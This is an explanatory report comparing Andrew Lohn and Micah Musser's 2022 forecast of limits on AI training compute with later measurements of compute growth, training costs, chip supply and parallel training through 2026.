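# How Andrew Lohn's forecast of limits on AI computing power compared with later events

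## What Lohn and Musser predicted and how they calculated it

The computing power used to train the largest AI models grew about tenfold every year from 2012 to 2018. In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser argued in *AI and Compute* (2022) that this pace could last a few more years at most and might already have ended. They wrote the paper as an issue brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that has advised policymakers on technology and security since 2019. Musser was a research analyst there, and Lohn leads its CyberAI Project. According to USCC's *Drew Lohn Bio* (2026), a biography for a US commission on relations with China, Lohn has a doctorate in electrical engineering, worked at the RAND Corporation before CSET, and served on the National Security Council staff in 2023 and 2024.

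"Compute" is short for computing power, and here it means the total number of calculations used to train one model. Each calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training takes so many of these that Lohn and Musser counted in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS is a speed of a thousand trillion operations per second, and a machine running at that speed for a day performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. A laptop would need several thousand years to do the calculations used to train GPT-3, the text generator that OpenAI released in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the total as 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, or 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

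The last term is doubling time, which is how long a growing quantity takes to double. A quantity with a doubling time of two years grows by about 40 percent a year, while one with a doubling time of 3.4 months grows to about 11.5 times its size in a year.

### The trend and its early critics

The 3.4-month doubling time comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), whose title Lohn and Musser reused. OpenAI's researchers estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems, starting with AlexNet, the 2012 image recognizer that made deep learning popular. They counted the additions and multiplications directly when a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed rate of use, typically a third. For AlexNet, which trained on two graphics chips (GPUs) for five or six days, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaFLOPS-days.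 They aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three. Training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, and the best-fitting trend was a doubling every 3.4 months. Before 2012, compute had doubled about every two years.

Better chips explained only part of this trend. OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Neither can continue indefinitely, and OpenAI conceded that cost would eventually be a limit. But it thought the trend could last several more years, and that it would be a mistake to be confident that it wouldn't.

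Within two months, Ryan Carey (2018) calculated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long such growth would remain affordable. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and assumed that the cost of the largest experiment would grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, after allowing for cheaper hardware. A government willing to spend up to 1 percent of US GDP, about $200 billion, on one experiment would reach its limit in five or six years. A technology company willing to spend up to $20 billion would reach its limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. The longest estimate, ten years, depended on much cheaper specialized hardware.

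Ben Garfinkel used the same data to argue, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, that if compute had been growing faster than anyone realized, people had overestimated both how long the growth could last and how much progress each unit of compute produced. The basic objection was more than three years old when Lohn and Musser took it up and added current prices, a count of the world's chips, and a date by which growth would reach its limits.

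### The cost calculation

Lohn and Musser started from the price of renting Google's AI chips, called TPUs, through its cloud service. At the advertised top speed of a TPU v3, one petaFLOPS-day of computation took about 57 hours and cost about $450. At that rate, training GPT-3 would have cost around $1.65 million.

Next they extended OpenAI's line past 2018 and named it the "compute demand trendline". On the day of GPT-3's release, the trendline was at 20,000 petaFLOPS-days, more than five times what GPT-3 used. Training a model with that much compute would have cost $9.4 million. By the end of 2021, five and a half doublings later, the trendline was at just over one million petaFLOPS-days, which would have cost more than $450 million and was far more than any model was known to have used.

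From there, Lohn and Musser kept doubling the cost and compared it with famously expensive projects. The doublings and the approximate GDP in the table follow from their figures. They assumed that GDP would grow 3 percent a year from its 2019 level.

| Point of comparison | Cost | Doublings after the end of 2021 | Date the trendline gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a laser fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | 3.0 | October 2022 |
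| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | 4.9 | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo program, as the same share of today's GDP | $450 billion | 10.0 | October 2024 |
| US GDP | about $26 trillion | 15.8 | June 2026 |

### Why rough inputs were good enough

Every input is crude, but even large errors in the cost or the budget have little effect on the predicted date. If a model on the trendline costs C today, the trendline reaches a budget B after 3.4 × log₂(B/C) months. If either figure is wrong by a factor of k, the date moves by 3.4 × log₂(k) months, which is 3.4 months for a twofold error, about 11 months for a tenfold error, and less than two years for a hundredfold error.

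Lohn and Musser deliberately underestimated costs to avoid exaggerating the problem. They assumed that chips run at their full advertised speed, although the best anyone achieves in practice is about 30 to 50 percent of it. For GPT-3, they thought $4.6 million was more accurate than their own estimate of $1.65 million. Applying that correction to the formula moves every date in the table five months earlier.

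Falling computing prices would delay the date when the trendline's cost passes US GDP. Prices had not been falling much at the time. Amazon's cloud GPU prices had been flat since at least 2017, and Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 delivered only 5 percent more standard-precision calculations per dollar than the V100 of 2017. Manufacturers had improved performance mostly in less precise arithmetic, and precision can be reduced only so far before models get worse. If a dollar buys twice as much compute every four years, the trendline's cost doubles every 3.7 months instead of every 3.4, and it passes US GDP in November 2026 instead of June. If a dollar buys twice as much every two years, the cost passes GDP in May 2027. In an endnote, Lohn and Musser tried a doubling every year, and the cost still passed GDP before the end of the decade.

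The logarithm shrinks errors in cost or budget, but the time until each crossing grows in direct proportion to the doubling time, which the brief took to be 3.4 months. With a doubling time of six months and the same $450 million starting point, the GDP crossing moves to about the end of 2029. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), published a month after the brief, used 123 systems instead of 15 and found a doubling time of about six months since 2010, with about ten months for a separate group of very large models since late 2015. (Jaime Sevilla later co-founded Epoch AI, the organization behind most later measurements.) A slower trend does not weaken the claim that 3.4-month doubling had to end, but it means the limit was further off than the table suggests.

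### Chips, and the traffic between them

Lohn and Musser, writing during a global chip shortage, next dropped the assumption that anyone with enough money can get enough chips. Manufacturers shipped 123 million GPUs in the second quarter of 2021, and Nvidia's 15 percent share works out at about 75 million a year. Data centers brought in 37 percent of Nvidia's revenue, so Lohn and Musser assigned 37 percent of its units, about 28 million, to data centers. Nvidia had around 80 percent of the data center market, so the total for all makers came to roughly 35 million accelerators (chips specialized for this sort of work) a year.

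Accelerators are usually assumed to last three years, which gives a stock of about 105 million. Lohn and Musser assumed that each one runs at 163 trillion operations per second, a speed that engineers had measured on A100s. Running the entire stock continuously for three years would provide about 19 billion petaFLOPS-days, which the trendline reaches in December 2025. A single model would by then need every accelerator in every data center for three years. To finish that month, it would have to start training at the end of 2022, on all the chips that data centers had received since 2019.

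Lohn and Musser acknowledged that their estimate of 35 million chips was almost certainly too high. Data-center chips cost more than gaming chips, so 37 percent of revenue corresponds to well under 37 percent of units. But this date, too, depends on the logarithm of the number of chips, so even a large error changes it little. They calculated that the breaking point would still arrive by December 2026 with ten times as many chips, and around the start of 2025 with a tenth as many.

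The remaining constraint is the engineering difficulty of splitting a model across many processors. Developers used to speed up training by giving each processor a full copy of the model and a different slice of the data. The largest models no longer fit on one processor, so developers have to split the model too. Lohn and Musser's example was Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from Nvidia and Microsoft with 530 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns). Each copy filled 280 GPUs, with its layers spread over 35 servers and each layer split across eight GPUs. Processors have to pass results to each other constantly, and at large enough scale they spend much of their time waiting for them.

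Lohn and Musser called this "arguably the main impediment" to larger models, and noted that some experts doubted whether developers could split transformers, the type of model behind GPT-3, much further than they already had. But they did less calculation for this constraint than for the others, and gave no date or number for it.

### What they actually forecast

The dates in the table are part of a *reductio ad absurdum*. Lohn and Musser assumed that the trend would continue, showed that a training run would then cost as much as the Apollo program in October 2024, and concluded that the trend would not continue. They did not expect such costs, so the brief was not wrong just because they did not occur. They also made a rough estimate that GPT-4, which did not yet exist, would cost about $200 million, but their main argument does not depend on it.

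The claims that later events can confirm or refute are these:

- The trendline "should be expected to break within two to three years at the latest", so by January 2025, and well before 2026 in any case.
- It may have broken already. In their words, "the impending slowdown may have already begun".
- Compute keeps growing, but more slowly. The trend "will probably slow rather than end abruptly".
- Cost, chip supply and the difficulty of parallel training are what slow it. They left open which would matter most, and called it "almost certain" that developers could not overcome all three well enough to keep the old pace.
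- No one spends the price of the Higgs boson search, $13.25 billion, on training a single model soon. That "seems improbable in the near term".
- Progress comes increasingly from more efficient algorithms and hardware, and from models built for particular applications.

The first of these predictions was very likely to be right. By Lohn and Musser's own figures, a model on the trendline would have cost about $60 billion to train in January 2024 and nearly $700 billion in January 2025, so the forecast could fail only if somebody paid roughly that much for one training run or if prices collapsed.

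The slowdown that Lohn and Musser predicted may already have happened. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute projected by the trendline. Nvidia's engineers had estimated that a model with a trillion parameters would take 42,000 petaFLOPS-days, and Lohn and Musser calculated that such a model would have been a year behind the trend if it had appeared in October 2021. According to their summary, GPT-3 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. AlphaGo Zero had already used 300,000 times as much in 2017. Compute had therefore doubled only once in a period when the trend required about nine doublings, which is hard to reconcile with their remark elsewhere that the 3.4-month pace had held "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. Alex Lyzhov had argued the year before, in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), that the trend stopped at about the time OpenAI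 published it. If Lyzhov was right, Lohn and Musser deserve less credit for predicting the slowdown and more for hedging their prediction.

The last claim on the list is the riskiest, and Lohn and Musser based their policy advice on it. They worried about a slowdown in compute growth because efficiency gains were too small to make up for it. By 2018, better algorithms had cut the compute needed to match AlexNet to a twenty-fifth of the 2012 figure, while the compute used for the largest models had risen 300,000-fold. They expected "a partial re-orientation away from the dominant strategy of the past decade", but did not expect AI progress to "grind to a halt". They pointed to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which needed only a few weeks on 16 TPUs.

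But a break in the trendline does not imply a change in where progress comes from. Any growth slower than a doubling every 3.4 months breaks the trendline. Compute that doubles every six months breaks it, but still grows 256-fold in four years. That conclusion also requires growth to slow so much that developers can no longer rely on it, and the cost calculation does not show how much growth will slow.

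## How fast training compute actually grew

Growth in training compute slowed from about 11.5 times to between four and five times a year. Most of the evidence comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute with a public database of AI models and the compute used to train them. The database began as the dataset for the February 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues. By September 2025 it covered more than 3,000 models, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

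When a developer publishes the compute it used, Epoch's staff record the figure. Otherwise they estimate it by much the same methods as OpenAI used in 2018. They label each estimate by its likely error: "Confident" means accurate within a factor of three, "Likely" within a factor of ten, and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. These margins would be too wide for most purposes, but the gap between the trendline and real models soon exceeded all of them.

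### The measured growth rates

Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled about every six months overall and every ten months for the largest models, or growth of 4.4 and 2.3 times a year. The lower rate is for the kind of model Lohn and Musser were writing about, but it is based on fewer than 20 models. The team picked these models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold to match, and warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise.

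In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 estimates and a simpler definition of a frontier model, as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Between 2010 and May 2024, frontier compute grew by a factor of 5.3 a year under the new definition and 3.7 under the old one. Growth slowed around 2018 and has averaged a factor of 4.2 a year since. For the ten largest language models, it slowed later, around mid-2020, to a factor of about five a year.

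The newest figure is from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on November 5, 2026. It shows training compute for frontier language models growing fivefold each year since 2020, or doubling every 5.2 months.

| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year (confidence interval) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 well-known systems | 2012 to 2018 | 11.5 times | 3.4 months |
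| Sevilla and colleagues | 98 notable models | 2010 to 2022 | 4.4 times (3.8 to 5.3) | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Largest models | 2016 to 2022 | 2.3 times (1.6 to 3.0) | 10 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Frontier models | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times (3.6 to 4.9) | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times (3.1 to 7.3) | 5.2 months |
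| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5 times (4 to 6) | 5.2 months |

The dashboard shows the compute trend among the five largest language models rising about 10,000-fold since 2020, with a doubling time of 5.2 months. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months, it would have risen about 1.2 million-fold over the same period.

Epoch AI has also checked the growth rate of frontier training compute against its three components. Since 2018, the number of chips used in a frontier training run has grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year, the length of the run by 1.5, and the speed of each chip by 1.4. For models with all three on record, the product has grown by a factor of about 4.3 a year, close to the 4.2 for the compute estimates. The check is only partly independent, because many of the compute estimates come from multiplying those same three quantities.

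Rates measured over short periods are much less certain. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, just after Lohn and Musser's brief, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4.4 times a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8 that barely includes the old pace. The total compute used to train individual models is better evidence that the old trend is over.

### GPT-4 and Grok 4 against the trendline

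At the end of 2021, Lohn and Musser's trendline was at about one million petaFLOPS-days, or 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. By the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 14.5 months later, the trendline had doubled 4.3 times, rising about 19-fold to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 80 times less. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the gap had grown to a factor of roughly 900 to 1,000.

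| Model | Release | Estimated compute (FLOP) | 3.4-month trendline (FLOP) | Shortfall | Growth of 4 to 5 times a year from GPT-3 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 5.5 times | Starting point |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 80 times | 1 to 3 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^28 | 200 times | 4 to 8 × 10^25 |
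| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^29 | 900 to 1,000 times | 4 to 11 × 10^26 |

Part of GPT-4's shortfall existed before Lohn and Musser started writing, because GPT-3 was already 5.5 times below the trendline. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months from GPT-3's actual total, GPT-4 would have used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 15 times its estimated total. Together, the two factors put GPT-4 about 80 times below the trendline. The trendline had reached GPT-4's level of compute in about May 2021, so GPT-4 was nearly two years behind. Grok 4 was nearly three years behind.

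Errors in the estimates are unlikely to explain why GPT-4 fell below the trendline. Its estimate would have to be 80 times too low, and even the "Speculative" label allows for an error of only a factor of 30.

The last column of the table shows how well the slower rate, four to five times a year, predicts training compute. Epoch AI itself did the calculations for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and both models fall within the predicted range. This is not quite a fair test, because the rate comes partly from data that include those models. So the researchers also asked what someone could have predicted using only models released before GPT-3. Training compute had grown 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times for frontier models. Growth of three to seven times a year from GPT-3 puts the largest model of March 2023 between 6.5 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenfold range that comfortably includes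 GPT-4.

### Lohn's kinked line and Epoch's reply

In December 2023, Lohn tested the slowdown himself in *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023). From Epoch's data, he kept only the models that had used at least 10 percent as much compute as the previous record holder. He then plotted their growth on a logarithmic chart and compared a straight line, which represents a constant growth rate, with a kinked line, which represents a rate that changed at some date.

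A kinked line can always fit the data at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters. Lohn therefore used two standard scores that penalize extra parameters. The odds that the straight line was the better description were one in fifty million by the Akaike information criterion. The kinked line also scored 32 points better on the Bayesian information criterion, where he counted a difference of five to ten points as strong evidence.

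Those results are overwhelming, but they only show which of two shapes fits better. A kinked line has a constant growth rate after the bend, so a good fit is evidence that growth slowed once, but not that it was still slowing in 2023. Lohn suggested it was when he wrote that it "appears to be slowing". He also pointed out that the gaps between OpenAI's GPT models had lengthened from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. Longer gaps are weak evidence of a slowdown because the jumps in compute can get bigger too. GPT-4 used about 60 times as much compute as GPT-3.

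Epoch AI reproduced the bend in its 2024 update, but objected that Lohn's way of choosing models was more sensitive to outliers than a running top ten. The main outliers are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two versions of DeepMind's Go program from 2017. They used far more compute than other models of the time, mostly to simulate games for training data. Lohn's rule counts a model only if it used at least a tenth as much compute as the record at the time, so one outlier raises the threshold for every later model, whereas in a running top ten it takes up only one place.

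Even in the top ten, the two AlphaGo models distort the fit by making growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. When Epoch AI included them, growth after the bend was 3.3 times a year, and the kinked line fit better than the straight one by 38 points on the Bayesian criterion. Without them, growth was 4.2 times a year and the lead was 21 points. The AlphaGo models therefore supply nearly half of the statistical evidence for a slowdown, but the remaining evidence is still very strong by Lohn's scale.

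The slowdown's exact shape is less certain than its existence. The researchers also tried a line with a sudden jump, which fitted better than the kinked line when the Go programs were included but slightly worse when they were left out. They warned that their growth rates and break date "aren't robust" to choices like these.

Lohn and Epoch AI agreed that growth in training compute had slowed, but disagreed about what had happened since. Epoch found no sign of slower growth at the frontier in the years up to May 2024. Two and a half years later, its dashboard still shows training compute growing fivefold a year.

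### When the trend broke

OpenAI's estimate that training compute doubled every 3.4 months was fair for the period it covered. When Sevilla and colleagues repeated the analysis for the years from AlexNet to the end of 2017, using 31 models instead of 15, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months. For the seven largest models of late 2015 to 2017, it was 3.0 months. From then until February 2022, the doubling time for the largest models was 8.7 months. Growth slowed within months of May 2018, when OpenAI published its analysis, and probably a little before then.

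Epoch AI's 2024 update points to the same time. Without the Go programs, the best-fitting break for frontier models is January 2018, with a range from October 2016 to August 2019. The update describes this range as an 80 percent interval in one place and a 90 percent interval in another. For the largest language models, the best-fitting break is June 2020, with a range from April 2019 to December 2021. All these dates are before Lohn and Musser's brief came out in January 2022.

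Their main forecast therefore predicted something that had already happened, most likely four years earlier, and their hedge was more accurate. These measurements also contradict their remark that the old pace had continued until GPT-3.

Language models may explain the impression. Between GPT-1 in 2018 and GPT-3 in 2020, the compute used to train OpenAI's text generators rose about 17,000-fold, far faster than the trendline. But they started very low and were catching up with a frontier set by game-playing programs, and their growth slowed to the frontier's pace once they reached it. Anyone following only the GPT series would have seen rapid growth up to GPT-3, even though the overall record hardly moved in those years.

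It is unclear whether there was ever a single trend to break. Sevilla and colleagues preferred to divide the models into two groups. In late 2015 a few companies began spending far more than anyone else, and their models used roughly 100 times as much compute as ordinary ones. OpenAI's trend line started in the ordinary group and ended in the expensive one, so some of its steepness came from a jump in budgets that a company could not repeat every year.

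Epoch AI tentatively offered a different explanation. Before 2018, experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so developers could expand quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to build. By either account, growth slowed because an unusually easy period had ended. The slowdown came years before the cost of training any model approached the costs in Lohn and Musser's table.

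### The largest known run, and what secrecy hides

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, seems to have used just under 10^27 FLOP in training, according to New York Times figures reported by Parekh (2026) in *AI Loops 101*. That is about twice the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used for Grok 4, which an undated and now outdated summary by Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. By September 2026 the trendline was at about 8 × 10^30 FLOP, some 8,000 times higher than Astra.

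Astra's total is low even by the slower trend. Growth of five times a year from Grok 4 would have produced a model more than six times as large as Grok 4 by September 2026, and growth of four to five times a year from GPT-3 would have produced one of 2 to 7 × 10^27 FLOP. Growth at the frontier may have slowed again since mid-2025. But the figure for Astra could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and another laboratory may have trained something larger without saying so. The public evidence is not enough to show which explanation is right. The dashboard's figure of five times a year is an average since 2020, so one slow year would barely change it.

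Companies often disclose too little to calculate a model's training compute. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced that Astra had trained on more than about 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, in a post that Daisuke Imaizumi (2026) quotes on a Japanese technology blog. Huang didn't say how long the training took, and six months on those chips would give three times as much compute as two months.

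In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Epoch's director told interviewer Daniel Filan how researchers work around such gaps. For Gemini Ultra, they guessed how many chips Google had used and for how long. They also compared its test scores with those of models whose compute they had already estimated, and worked out how much compute it would have needed to score that well. Both methods gave roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP, though Sevilla said the answer could be off by a factor of five. He also said the leading laboratories had become more reluctant to share details over the previous couple of years.

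Epoch also dates each model by its public release, so its data can lag behind what companies have already trained. Sevilla told Filan that the models companies were training or testing internally might be two to four times larger than the public ones. When compute grows fivefold a year, a six-month delay in release is enough to produce a 2.2-fold gap.

Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported on the world's AI computing capacity for the New York Times in August 2026, and found the industry so opaque that they relied on estimates from Epoch and similar groups. A newspaper figure that agrees with Epoch's therefore may not independently confirm it.

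This makes it hard to say whether training compute at the frontier now grows threefold or sixfold a year. But no laboratory could be hiding a model on the old trendline. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, can compute as fast as 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. Each H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so the whole site, running at full speed, would need about 170 years to reach the trendline's 8 × 10^30 FLOP.

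## Whether cost, chip supply and parallel training became limits

Cost, chip supply or the difficulty of parallel training would each have ended the 3.4-month doubling trend by now, but none has yet stopped training compute from growing. Since 2022, developers have paid for much larger runs, bought the chips for them, and connected far more chips than most people in 2022 thought practical.

### The guess about GPT-4

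Lohn and Musser defined GPT-4 as a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3, with 17.5 trillion parameters. They put that size into a scaling law, an equation that OpenAI researchers had fitted in 2020 to relate compute, data and size to performance, to calculate the minimum compute needed for training. They then estimated the cost from cloud prices.

| | Projection, January 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
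|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 17.5 trillion | About 1.8 trillion, by unconfirmed reports |
| Training compute | At least 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP | About 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chips | 7,600 for a year | About 25,000 for roughly three months |
| Cost | About $200 million | $40 million to over $100 million, depending on what counts |

The compute estimate was within a factor of two, although the estimated model size was off by a factor of ten. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). At 17.5 trillion parameters, 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP is enough for only about 370 billion tokens, or one token for every 47 parameters. The 2020 scaling law favored very large models like this, trained on relatively little text.

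In March 2022, two months after the brief came out, DeepMind researchers overturned that advice with a model called Chinchilla. They found that training on about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of its compute. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay from 2025, uses this result to project how much text future models will need. At that ratio, 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP trains a model with about 570 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens. That is one-thirtieth of the projected GPT-4's parameters and 30 times as much text, for the same compute.

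This was partly luck. If Lohn and Musser had known about Chinchilla and still assumed 17.5 trillion parameters, their compute estimate would have been nearly 2,000 times too high. But they were roughly right about OpenAI's budget. They expected OpenAI to use about 120 times GPT-3's compute, and it used about 60 times.

Estimates of GPT-4's cost vary because they count different things. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that it had cost more than $100 million, without saying what that included. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, put the final training run at $40 million, counting only electricity and the value the hardware lost while OpenAI was using it. Buying that hardware would have cost $800 million. Cloud rental prices, which Lohn and Musser used, gave totals about twice as high on average as counting electricity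 and lost hardware value, which implies around $80 million for GPT-4. Lohn and Musser's figure was $200 million for about twice as much compute, so their price per calculation was also fairly close.

They also estimated that training a model with 100 trillion parameters would take 83,000 GPUs running for a year, or about 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and cost over $2 billion, which they considered "well within the budgetary capacity of a nation-state". Three and a half years later, xAI, a private company, released Grok 4, which took slightly more compute to train.

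### How fast training costs have risen

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final training run for frontier models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Calculating the cost from rental prices gave nearly the same rate. They projected that the most expensive publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. On its dashboard, Epoch AI now estimates that training costs are growing 3.5 times a year.

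Other forecasters expected much less spending than Lohn and Musser did. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 for subject experts and people with strong forecasting records. Participants at the low end expected the most expensive training run to cost less than $40 million in 2024, less than $110 million in 2030, and no more than $200 million in 2050. They argued that costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years and that companies were trying to cut them. The experts began with higher forecasts, then lowered them after discussion. Altman's figure for GPT-4 was already close to the low-end participants' maximum for 2030.

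Lohn and Musser's cost calculation gives much later dates when it uses measured growth rates. The table starts from GPT-4's release in March 2023. The first column uses Altman's cost figure and the dashboard's growth rate, though the two sources may define cost differently. The second column takes both numbers from Cottier and colleagues. The dates were calculated for this report and are not published forecasts.

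| Point of comparison | $100 million, growing 3.5 times a year | $40 million, growing 2.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility ($3.5 billion) | Early 2026 | Spring 2028 |
| Search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) | Early 2027 | Late 2029 |
| A year of Apollo ($450 billion) | Late 2029 | Late 2033 |
| US GDP | 2033 | 2038 |

Even the faster column reaches US GDP about seven years later than the original trendline, and it is probably still too fast. It implies an $8 billion training run in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the full cost of installing one Blackwell chip, the kind OpenAI used for Astra, at about $55,000. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed, Astra's total of just under 10^27 FLOP would have taken about 32,000 chip-years. At Cottier and colleagues' rate of depreciation, those chip-years would have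 cost roughly $560 million, or 14 times their figure for GPT-4. Costs would then have grown by a factor of about 2.1 a year between the two models. The estimate is rough, but no known training run has come close to costing as much as the Higgs search, a level of spending that Lohn and Musser thought improbable for a single model in the near term.

### The whole compute bill

Companies spend far more on compute than their largest training run costs, because they also pay for experiments and for inference (running finished models for users). In an endnote, Lohn and Musser cited Nvidia's claim that inference accounts for 80 to 90 percent of the compute used in AI applications.

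Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in just three months, July to September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's president testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. A training run like Astra's would cost about 1 percent of that $50 billion.

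The AI industry as a whole has already passed one of Lohn and Musser's benchmarks, the Apollo program, which took 2.2 percent of US GDP in a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that capital spending on AI will approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3 percent of US GDP. But this money pays for chips and buildings that serve thousands of models and more than a billion users, whereas Lohn and Musser asked whether anyone would spend that much on one model.

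Much of the money is borrowed. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly that much debt to the program, with $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for five data centers. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centers. Lenders also put up $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, at 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt. Epoch concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

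That conclusion depends on revenue continuing to rise. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an operating loss of $567 million, and it has committed to $895 billion of compute, as Luis Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal 13 years of revenue. The largest cloud companies were on course to spend more on equipment and buildings in that quarter than their businesses brought in, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Cost has probably held growth below the old trend, since budgets cannot grow tenfold every year, but it has not yet forced companies to stop increasing their budgets.

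### Chips and their prices

Lohn and Musser's figure of 35 million data-center accelerators a year was far too high, as they suspected. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most advanced chips, made one to two million of Nvidia's H100s in 2024. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs, another of the largest product lines, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

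Faster chips made up for most of the difference. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold computing capacity equal to about 20 million H100s, which would perform about 8 × 10^21 operations per second at 40 percent of their top speed. Lohn and Musser's 105 million chips would have performed 1.7 × 10^22. They had calculated that the trendline would need every chip by December 2025, and their world total was only about twice the real one that month. Under their formula, using the real total moves the date less than four months earlier.

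Lohn's forecast was too pessimistic about prices. It was based on the compute that a dollar buys doubling every four years, or every two at best, but Epoch AI has measured a doubling every 1.7 years since 2023. Falling prices made little difference when training compute was growing faster, but they matter more now that growth is slower. Training compute increases fivefold a year, and cheaper computation supplies a factor of about 1.5, so budgets need to grow only about 3.4-fold.

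Compute per dollar hardly improved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026 as Anthropic and OpenAI competed for capacity. Lohn and Musser had warned that prices might rise if demand exceeded supply, and in that respect the shortage they described has returned.

The supply of new chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a sixfold rise in 2023. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest run's share of new capacity will double each year. Training Grok 4 used only about 0.2 percent of what the 20 million H100-equivalents could do in a year, so the share would take nine doublings, until about 2034, to reach 100 percent.

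A single company will run short of chips much sooner, because it has only some of the world's supply and must divide it between training, experiments and customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent. OpenAI's compute has been growing fourfold a year, while the world's has been growing threefold. If the two companies started with 20 percent and both kept OpenAI's pace, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. From then on, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production.

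### Training on many chips at once

Developers have exceeded the limits of 2022 most in parallel training, which Lohn and Musser called arguably the most important constraint. Their example of how complicated it had become was Megatron-Turing NLG, which used 4,480 GPUs in 2021. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 the next year. xAI then built Colossus, a data center in Memphis with more than 100,000 H100s, to train Grok 3. That is over 20 times as many GPUs as Megatron-Turing NLG used, so the experts who doubted that anyone could split transformers much further were wrong.

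A training run no longer has to fit in one building, either. Google spread the training of Gemini Ultra over several data centers in 2023. This works best when each site holds complete copies of the model and processes its own share of the data, because the sites then exchange results only once per training step. Splitting a single layer across chips requires much more frequent exchanges, so developers keep those chips close together.

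Parallel training still has a limit because training happens in steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, combine their results and update the model before starting the next one. Adding chips shortens the calculation but not the minimum time messages take to travel between them. Bigger batches give each chip more to do, but beyond a certain size the extra data does little to improve each update.

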